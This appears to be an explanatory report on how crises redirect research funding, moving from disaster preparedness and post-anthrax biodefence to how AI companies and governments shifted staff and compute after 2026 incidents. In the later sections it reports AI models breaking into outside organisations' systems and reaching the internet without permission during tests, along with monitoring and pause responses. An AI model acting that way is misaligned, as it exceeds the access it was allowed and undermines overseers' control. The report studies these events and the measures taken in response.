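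Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so an extra 1% of spending, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and after allowing for 6% annual depreciation and 4% interest, the total value of a dollar spent on preparedness comes to about $15.

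The $15 estimate is uncertain. The margin of error around the 0.105% gives a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the savings in one cycle, and therefore about $3 to $27 for the total, so even the low end is well above a dollar. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might be worth less.

Voters in Healy and Malhotra's study may have cared less about when a benefit arrived than about whether it reached them personally. Further tests showed that voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes.

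Research benefits nearly everyone a little, but rarely through direct payments. If the finding applies to research, politicians would gain few votes from funding it either before or after a crisis, and those who fund it in response to one must have other reasons, such as pressure from experts or a wish to be seen acting. This inference goes some way beyond the evidence, since the study covers only natural disasters and presidential elections.

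The same data show one threat displacing another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift towards terrorism. If grants to fire departments are included, most of them related to terrorism, preparedness spending roughly doubled, from $1.75 to $3.55, so the fall isn't visible in the total.

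### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people. The government responded with a large research programme on diseases that terrorists might spread. Most of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research.

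The figures in the table come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Budgets are in millions of dollars, and the 2005 grant numbers are estimates. Project grants are the usual way of paying university scientists.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Other budget | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
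| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

Biodefence rose from 2% to 39% of the institute's budget in four years. The budget for other research grew by 32% over the same period.

In early 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni, arguing that funding had gone to germs that rarely make anyone ill, at the expense of more important work. Grants for research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold since 2001, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Grants for research on germs that are not potential weapons had fallen by 27%, according to Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding*. The microbiologists blamed the institute's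 decision in 2001–02 to prioritize biodefence and called the result a crisis for microbiology, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005).

The signatories had received grants through two groups of NIH review committees or had served on those committees, so they knew the field well but also had a stake in the outcome. The institute also had a stake in defending its programme. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that another 77 scientists, employed by NIH, soon made similar criticisms.

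The institute replied that the biodefence money was new. The administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research, and if NIH hadn't received the money, it would have gone to another agency, such as the Department of Defense. By the institute's account, other microbiologists had lost nothing and might even have gained. Before 2003, the general microbiology budget had paid for research on germs such as anthrax and plague. Once those projects were paid for with biodefence money, the general budget had room for others.

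NIAID also criticised the letter's method. The signatories had compared grants awarded in the five fiscal years from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded between the start of fiscal 2001 and January 2005, a period of only four years and four months. If they didn't adjust for this, a steady rate of awards would have looked like a 13% fall, and the reported fall of 27% would mean a fall of about 16% in the annual rate.

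The letter also counted grants from only four review committees. The number of committees reviewing the institute's grants on bacterial physiology (how bacteria work) rose from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004, so other committees may have reviewed some of the missing grants. The institute pointed out that its grants in that subject had increased when all the committees were counted. But this total includes biodefence grants, so it doesn't show whether other research on bacteria had shrunk.

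The institute's own table shows a smaller decline that is harder to dismiss. Between 2003 and 2005, the number of project grants outside biodefence fell by 198, or about 6%, while the number of biodefence grants rose by 396.

The institute blamed the fall in grants on rising costs. Its spending on those other project grants rose by 9% in the same two years, but the average cost of a grant rose by 16%, so the money paid for fewer of them. A comparison with the rest of NIH supports this explanation. Outside biodefence, the institute's budget grew by about 8% between 2003 and 2005, and NIH's whole budget grew by about 7%. NIH had just finished doubling its budget, and growth had slowed across the agency, so the fall probably had more to do with that slowdown than with anthrax.

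This comparison can't rule out that Congress might have given NIH as a whole more money if it had not just spent so much on biodefence. It also can't show how funding changed within the category of other research, which included malaria, tuberculosis and HIV as well as basic bacteriology. The signatories' narrower complaint about basic bacteriology could therefore be right even though the institute's totals are accurate. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers University microbiologist who organised the letter, said in 2007 that the complaint was still true, according to OpEdNews.

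The new money did not immediately increase the number of microbiologists. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, the institute didn't deny it, but replied that they were still contributing to knowledge of infectious disease and that the programme had created training places for younger scientists. This is a reasonable answer where the old and new work overlapped, as they often did. The biodefence list included more than 50 organisms, among them *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis. The answer is less reassuring for researchers in unrelated areas, such as soil bacteria, if their collaborators leave to study plague.

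The kind of research changed as well. In 2005, project grants made up about 61% of the institute's spending outside biodefence but only 29% of its biodefence spending. The rest of the biodefence money presumably paid for things such as contracts, laboratories and the institute's own research. The institute said it had emphasised product development, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Congress also created a separate reserve fund, Project BioShield, to buy such products once companies had developed them. The emergency therefore favoured work with a visible use, although the institute still funded basic studies of how dangerous bacteria cause disease.

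### A pandemic and a world war

The effect of COVID-19 is harder to interpret because, in spring 2020, universities closed laboratories and hospitals stopped enrolling patients in many clinical trials. Research on cancer or heart disease would have slowed even if no scientist or funder had turned to the virus. A fall in the number of papers or trials on other diseases therefore reflects both the lockdowns and the shift of scientists and funding to the virus.

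Timing could help separate the effects of closed laboratories from those of scientists switching to coronavirus research. The effects of the closures should fade within a few years of reopening, as delayed experiments finish and journals publish the results. But a scientist who has set up a coronavirus laboratory and won a five-year grant for it may never return to her old subject. New grants awarded after the laboratories reopened would therefore be better evidence of lasting displacement than papers published in 2020.

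The pandemic also showed that an emergency response can depend on years of earlier research. The first mRNA vaccines reached the public within a year of the outbreak, but they relied on a way of modifying RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published in 2005. That same year, the US biodefence programme was using money from the anthrax emergency to fund research on the coronavirus that causes SARS, a relative of the one behind COVID-19. This funding helped support a field that was needed in the pandemic 15 years later.

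The Second World War is the best-known example of a crisis that left research stronger. In 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The office paid universities and companies to work on military projects, including radar and the mass production of penicillin. Most of this work was urgent and applied. In 1945, Bush argued that the war's medical advances had been possible only because of prewar basic research, and he called for the government to fund more of it in peacetime. The war greatly increased total spending on research but probably reduced the share that went to long-term research.

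Bush's office closed in 1947, but much of what it had started continued. NIH took over some of its medical contracts. In 1946 the Navy created the Office of Naval Research, which supported basic science at universities, and in 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation. The government also kept paying universities to do research under contract, which it had seldom done before the war.

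So much survived partly because the wartime programme was so large. The US government spent far more on it than it had ever spent on university science, so the programme could build new laboratories as well as borrow existing ones. The war also lasted long enough for students to become experienced researchers and for universities to learn how to manage large government contracts. A six-month emergency would mostly have moved existing experts from one problem to another.

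The new institutions mattered too, but it is hard to say how much because the Cold War began almost at once. The government might have kept paying for physics and electronics out of fear of the Soviet Union even without the new agencies, and the agencies might have shrunk without that fear. The American experience after 1945 may therefore be better evidence of what happens to research budgets when one emergency follows another than of what happens when an emergency ends.

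Biodefence had no equivalent of the Cold War, although fear of terrorism lasted for years. Its funding survived partly because the government soon moved it into the institute's regular budget. In 2002, some of the money came from a one-off supplement from Congress. From 2003, biodefence had its own budget line at the institute, whose existing staff, review committees and grant-holders had reason to defend it the following year. Much of the US government's money for COVID-19 came through emergency bills, which gave it a weaker claim on later budgets.

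### What to look for five years later

A surge in funding can leave a field in very different conditions, which may be hard to predict from the first year's figures. Suppose a hypothetical field has 100 researchers, 40 of them on work that is slow to produce results, and a crisis brings money for 50 more.

| Outcome | Before the crisis | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money becomes permanent and pays for training | 100, of whom 40 slow-payoff | 150, of whom 30 slow-payoff | 150, of whom 50 slow-payoff |
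| New money runs out and few researchers move back | 100, of whom 40 slow-payoff | 150, of whom 30 slow-payoff | 100, of whom 30 slow-payoff |

In the first year, total funding grows equally in both fields, and each loses ten slow-payoff researchers. By the fifth year, slow-payoff research has grown by a quarter in one field and shrunk by a quarter in the other, even though total funding there has returned to its starting level.

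The US institute's biodefence programme looks more like the first row, at least in money. The institute's planned budget for fiscal 2006 was 2.1 times its budget for fiscal 2001, the last before the attacks. The share for research outside biodefence had fallen from 98% to 62%, but the amount had risen by 35%, or about 11% in real terms if research costs rose by 4% a year. The biodefence budget was still at its highest level, though it had almost stopped growing.

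Those budgets are only part of the answer, because they don't show how many microbiologists had left basic bacteriology or whether younger ones had replaced them. To find out, someone would have to list the researchers who worked on a slow problem before the emergency and check what they worked on five years later.

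## Where did AI companies move people and compute after the 2026 incidents?

After an emergency in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved people and compute away from training and product work. Most of what they moved seems to have gone to security, monitoring and the alignment of their next models. Neither company appears to have announced extra resources for research that is slow to produce results, and it is unclear whether any such project lost staff or compute.

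In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its three only after a newspaper asked, according to KTVU. Outsiders know about these events mainly from the companies, and an interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside can tell whether they left anything out.

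### Pauses and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. This kind of training improves a model by trial and error. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs to test its safeguards.

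A pause frees chips, but its length is a poor measure of how much compute safety work gained. The smaller jobs presumably needed far less compute than the largest run would have, and OpenAI could have given the rest to safety researchers, other experiments or ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's new monitoring system covers the company's riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute used by that work. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 6. OpenAI also said it was putting much more compute into chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the text a model writes while working through a problem, so that staff can step in sooner when a model misbehaves.

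At the end of September, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI now monitored all its training runs and had shifted between 5% and 10% of the company's compute from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). At the level of spending Epoch AI estimated for 2024, that share would be worth $340 million to $680 million a year, roughly what the eleven philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. OpenAI's spending has presumably grown a lot since 2024.

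Monitoring alone could account for all of Chen's figure. If training used half of OpenAI's compute and monitoring added 20% to every run, the monitors would need 10% of the total. If training used a quarter, they would need 5%. Lighter monitoring of ordinary runs would leave more compute for other safety work, but the figure could be accurate even if alignment research got no extra compute.

The shift is also several times larger than the 1% to 2% of compute that the Superalignment team reportedly received. OpenAI was able to move this much compute to safety within about two months, once its leaders considered the need urgent. All of that compute would count towards the company's 20% promise as Altman reworded it in 2024.

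In August, OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Production engineers usually keep a company's live systems running. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, made the change, according to the same article. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI had, we can't tell how many moved.

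In late September, OpenAI paused training again, this time on its latest models, after disclosing another incident in which its agents had reached the public internet without permission. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards in place. By 19 November, OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The releases don't show when training resumed, because OpenAI may have done most of the training for these models before the pause.

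### Engineers and a training delay at Anthropic

Constantin reports that Anthropic said in August it saw no need to slow down. It had changed its mind by 26 October, when it disclosed in a filing to sell shares that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

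On 30 November, Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if necessary. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), so it did not stop Anthropic's work on capabilities.

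Staff transfers are probably the better measure of Anthropic's response. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models for users). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. This second group equals more than a quarter of the 373 safety staff that the disputed outside count found at four companies combined. Anthropic did not say how the staff were divided among the four kinds of work or when the engineers would return.

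Amodei also announced an experimental limit on how Anthropic uses its new models. For 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on making future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety research as soon as the company clears it for internal use.

The table lists the reported shifts of staff and compute, including pauses that may have freed compute.

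| When | Company | What moved or stopped | From | To | Who says so | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning | Training of models due for release | Strengthening and attacking its own research systems | OpenAI, in Constantin | Security, though the use of the freed chips is unknown |
| August | OpenAI | Largest planned training run, on hold | Training | Partly smaller runs to test safeguards | OpenAI, in Constantin | Cannot be classified |
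| August | OpenAI | Compute equal to about 20% of the cost of the work covered | Not stated | Watching the riskiest work | OpenAI, in Constantin | Monitoring |
| August | OpenAI | A quarter of production engineers | Production engineering | Security infrastructure | One unnamed person, in The Indian Express | Security |
| By 30 September | OpenAI | 5% to 10% of compute | Training | Safety work, including monitoring | Chen, in Newsroom America | Monitoring, with an unknown remainder |
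| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models, paused | Training | Not stated | A spokesperson, in Newsroom America | Cannot be classified |
| Before 30 November | Anthropic | Dozens of technical staff | Mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Amodei, in Mathur | Mixed, in unknown proportions |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | More than 100 further staff | Not stated | The same projects | Amodei, in Mathur | Mixed, in unknown proportions |
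| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, delayed at least six weeks | Training | Protecting weights and improving alignment | Amodei, in StanislavKrym | Security and alignment of the next model |

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman also wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. That claim is too vague to compare with the others because it doesn't include the step's length or starting date.

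### Did slow-payoff research lose anything?

No row in the table is clearly slow-payoff research. Anthropic's alignment work is the most likely to include some, because "alignment" can mean fixing next year's model or working out how to supervise AI that nobody can build yet.

The projects Anthropic described are mostly about the next model. According to Mathur, Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and the environments in which models learn by trial and error. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. The engineers' backgrounds also suggest a focus on the next model, since someone who has spent years on pretraining can help with a run that starts in January but might need a long time to become useful on a theoretical problem.

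One project could have a longer-lasting effect. Before adopting a major new training method, Anthropic now assesses whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Rejecting a method that would hide models' reasoning may make every later model easier to supervise. This is still near-term work, because the company uses the result in its next training run, but it might preserve options that researchers on longer-term projects will need.

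Anthropic's account suggests that it did not cut slow-payoff safety research to staff its response. Its first transfers came mainly from teams that build and run models, though some may have come from elsewhere, and Mathur doesn't report where the later group of more than 100 came from. OpenAI's 5% to 10% of compute also came from training. If a company drew all the resources for its new safety work from building and running models, slow-payoff research would keep its existing resources but make up a smaller share of safety work.

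An announcement about transfers into safety would not show whether existing safety staff had put aside slow projects to help with the new monitoring. They are quite likely to do this in an emergency, because the people best able to build a good monitor are often those who have studied models for years.

The response also takes up the time of researchers outside the companies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four independent groups to assess its safety from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Another, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability and will use it mainly to monitor and debug training runs. These researchers may learn things that remain useful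 after the assessment, because they get to study unreleased models, but they can't spend those months on slower projects of their own.

OpenAI also lost three safety researchers when it dismissed them for allegedly passing on sensitive information without following its procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The researchers said they had acted within their remit, and OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns. In a letter to the board, they warned that the text a model writes as it reasons may become unreadable to the people supervising it. That would affect both current monitoring and the supervision of future models. An OpenAI research manager fully agreed with their recommendations.

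Anthropic's 14-day rule might help research that is slow to produce results a little. For two weeks, alignment researchers don't have to compete with capabilities researchers for the newest model. However, the staff who test models and build safeguards will want it in the same two weeks, and a manager deciding whether the model is safe to release will probably give those staff priority.

### How far did the incidents cause the shifts?

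OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards for two separate reasons, the Hugging Face break-in and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. Constantin reports that Astra did so well in internal tests on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk. Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced the pause eleven days after those results, so it might have slowed down that month even without the break-in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to the escape alone, which was probably too simple.

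OpenAI's conduct before July is better evidence that the break-in mattered. Months earlier, employees had warned executives, including Brockman, that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training, according to a New York Times report that Newsroom America summarises. Employees had been complaining about security for much longer. Five people told The Indian Express that staff had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and some thought managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI made its big changes to monitoring and security only after the break-in.

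These accounts also cast some doubt on the idea that competition mostly spares near-term work such as security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". If he and the other critics are right, managers may have seen the benefit of preventing a break-in as too remote until one occurred. OpenAI disputes their description. Its spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

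Anthropic's case is less clear. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The purpose of the delay gives this some support. Much of Anthropic's effort went into protection against theft, which would not have prevented most of the summer's incidents because they involved models getting out of tests.

Amodei had offered another explanation in September, when he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Faster progress would be a reason to delay a new model even if every test had gone smoothly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reported that Pachocki expressed a similar worry that month and said he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

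But Amodei denied only that a particular incident triggered the training delay, so the incidents may still have influenced the transfers of staff. Together, the summer's incidents may also have contributed to the delay by changing what Anthropic considered safe enough, even if no single one triggered it. The company had disclosed its own three break-ins at the end of July and still saw no need to slow down in August, but by late October it had delayed a training run.

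Both companies also have reasons to explain their decisions the way they do. OpenAI had caused a public break-in and would look more responsible if it changed as a result. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and its investors would rather hear that it was acting ahead of trouble than responding to it. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially any plans for staff and compute that predate July.

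### Publicity, advantage or catching up?

Some critics doubt that the companies gave up much. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will be able to see when the run begins. It accepts that the company probably moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Its main complaint is that products kept shipping. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, the second ten days before its shares began trading.

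A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. In that case the delay could be real but set Anthropic back very little. Another commenter thought someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, though they could have been wrong about its cost or pleased by other news.

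Amodei's essay called for laws that would require other companies to slow down too, and critics such as Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of an AI video start-up, see this as an attempt to gain a regulatory advantage. Le Pogam argued that large developers can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This could happen even if Amodei is sincere, since a rule can reduce risk and also protect the companies that are already ahead. But Le Pogam's argument is about the proposed laws, so it is no reason to doubt that Anthropic moved its engineers.

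Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also considers a six-week delay substantial. It would be if Anthropic lost all six weeks, but it probably lost less because smaller-scale research continued.

OpenAI faces a related criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, one of its former safety engineers. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she argues that talk of models acting autonomously makes them look powerful and distracts from the company's neglect of basic engineering. If she is right, much of OpenAI's response was overdue maintenance. The transferred engineers would still be doing useful work, but counting their transfer as new investment in AI safety research would be misleading. Chen described the break-ins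 as accidents during the testing of experimental models and said OpenAI had since dropped the flawed procedures.

Some critics share the companies' worries and want more evidence. Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with Pachocki's warning but said people might dismiss it as self-interested hype unless OpenAI explained its reasons more fully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed many of Amodei's proposals but considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

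Independent evaluators could settle part of the dispute. Amodei wants them to have the same kind of access as employees, and he accepts that the public will otherwise struggle to trust companies' safety claims. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet provided the full access it promised. OpenAI's first assessments will examine alignment and safeguards, so they may not cover how the company divided its staff and compute. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's cluster logs could check the training delay fairly easily by comparing the planned and actual start dates and seeing which jobs used the chips in between.

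### Did rivals slow down?

Newsroom America reports that Google's AI division had joined the calls for a slower pace, but Google's release schedule shows no obvious slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That website is a weak source, but Mowshowitz also reported two new Google models in the same month. A company may release a model months after training it, so Google could have delayed its next large training run without telling anyone.

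Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed an industry-wide slowdown, according to Mediafax, even though one of Meta's models had broken into another company during a test. His opposition doesn't show whether Meta delayed any of its own models or moved staff to safety. Still, companies with similar incidents publicly drew different conclusions, so the incidents alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic announced what they did.

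OpenAI and Anthropic also kept competing. Chen said that OpenAI would not let itself fall far behind the frontier. In early November, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At twice the pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before.

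## How steady is money from governments and philanthropy?

Where figures exist, the amount of government money for AI safety has been fairly steady, but ministers have changed what it is for. Philanthropic money is less steady because it comes from a few donors, one of whom went bankrupt in 2022, and a growing part of it depends on AI companies' share prices. The OpenAI Foundation and a fund that Anthropic has proposed could eventually give away more than all other AI safety funders combined, but neither has publicly reserved any of that money for safety research.

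### Britain changes the name and keeps the budget

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute tests advanced models, often before their release, and studies ways to make them safer. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

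The change came a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and days after Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The British government may therefore have wanted to stay close to Washington. Its hope that AI would bring economic growth is another plausible reason. No incident prompted the change, and Kyle presented it as a natural next step.

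The new name did no obvious harm to the budget. Four months later, the government's spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, plans to spread this evenly, at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is 9% less than the £66 million it lists for the year before, and inflation will reduce its value further. But a manager hiring for a four-year project can at least see a budget for every year. CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) notes that this was the government's first multi-year research budget since 2022.

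AISI's name is also an unreliable guide to what it funds. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. The project began with about £15 million and had over £27 million for some 60 projects by the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project. The topics range from mathematical theory to experiments on existing models, so only some of this research is slow to produce results.

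OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and others also gave support. The public programme therefore depends partly on companies that could stop giving in a bad year.

AISI also runs a £5 million Challenge Fund that gives each project up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund's subjects include preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, which are mostly near-term problems.

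### A slower bet at ARIA

Britain's clearest example of safety research that is slow to produce results is at a different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky projects that could have large benefits. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In the original design, experts describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, mathematically and state which outcomes would be unsafe. An AI then proposes a way to run the grid and supplies a proof that it will avoid those outcomes with a stated probability. A much simpler program checks the proof, so the operators don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

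This could fail at several points. The description of the grid may be wrong, and nobody knows how to write one for something as complicated as a society. But ARIA exists to fund projects that may fail, and its budget looks secure. The agency had £800 million for its first five years and will get at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. That raises its average annual budget from £160 million to at least £250 million. The increase doesn't guarantee funding for Safeguarded AI, because ARIA's programme directors can change direction or stop a project that isn't working.

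### The autumn 2026 Budget

The British government made its largest recent decision on AI security after the summer's break-ins. On 24 October 2026, the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified by the need to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The trade association techUK added up the security measures in *Budget Bytes* (2026):

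| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute, in addition to its existing budget | £120 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems | £70 million |
| First phase of a National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Total | £415 million |

The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

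AISI's extra £120 million equals half of its four-year settlement. If the government spread it over the three years from 2027/28, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. The published descriptions don't reserve any of it for alignment. If AISI spent a fifth of it on alignment research, that field would get £24 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. If AISI spent it all on testing and security, research that takes longer to produce results would keep its current funding but make up a smaller share of the budget.

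The other measures are almost entirely near-term. The biosecurity initiative will also receive up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is nominally more than AISI's increase. But credits can't pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value.

The incidents were probably an important cause of the increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to the concern that followed them, and the unit for rogue agents would be hard to explain without them. Two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had also shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. But techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission, and Healey may have had different priorities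 from his predecessor, Rachel Reeves. The incidents may explain the size of the package better than its individual items.

### The United States: an institute and some grants

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, a small fraction of what Britain was spending. The institute mainly tested models and wrote guidance for developers.

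In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable national-security risks, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. In September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The immediate cause was a change of government. President Joe Biden's administration had created the institute, and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Competition with China shaped the new mission, but it predated the election, so it can't explain the timing by itself. Most of the institute's work had been near-term from the start, so the new mission probably took little away from research that is slow to produce results.

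Competition with China can also be a reason to fund such research. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, called for investment in interpretability and in ways of controlling AI systems and making them more reliable, partly because the armed forces can't depend on systems they don't understand. Congress still has to provide the money, though.

More of the government's long-term research has come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. It asked researchers for ways to show that systems that learn from data will stay safe, including in conditions their designers did not foresee. The first awards, worth about $11 million, went out that autumn. Some of this work deals with robots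 and other existing machines, but the methods may take years to become useful for the largest AI models.

NSF grants usually last several years, and how steady they are depends partly on their type. The agency commits the whole amount of a standard grant at the start. With a continuing grant, it commits only the first instalment and pays the rest if Congress provides the money and the project makes good progress.

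Neither source is completely safe. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched the new administration's priorities. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress made a much smaller cut. A researcher can therefore lose a grant even when the agency's budget hardly changes.

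The federal response to the 2026 incidents has so far focused more on companies' conduct than on public research. In September, company leaders signed an agreement at the White House that encourages them to monitor models during training and appoint an external auditor, according to The National. The companies would pay for these near-term measures. Trump also opposes regulating AI because he thinks it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

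### Smaller national programmes

Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its research between government-directed projects and independent projects run through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The independent projects leave some room for questions that no department needs answered soon. Canada also supports Britain's Alignment Project.

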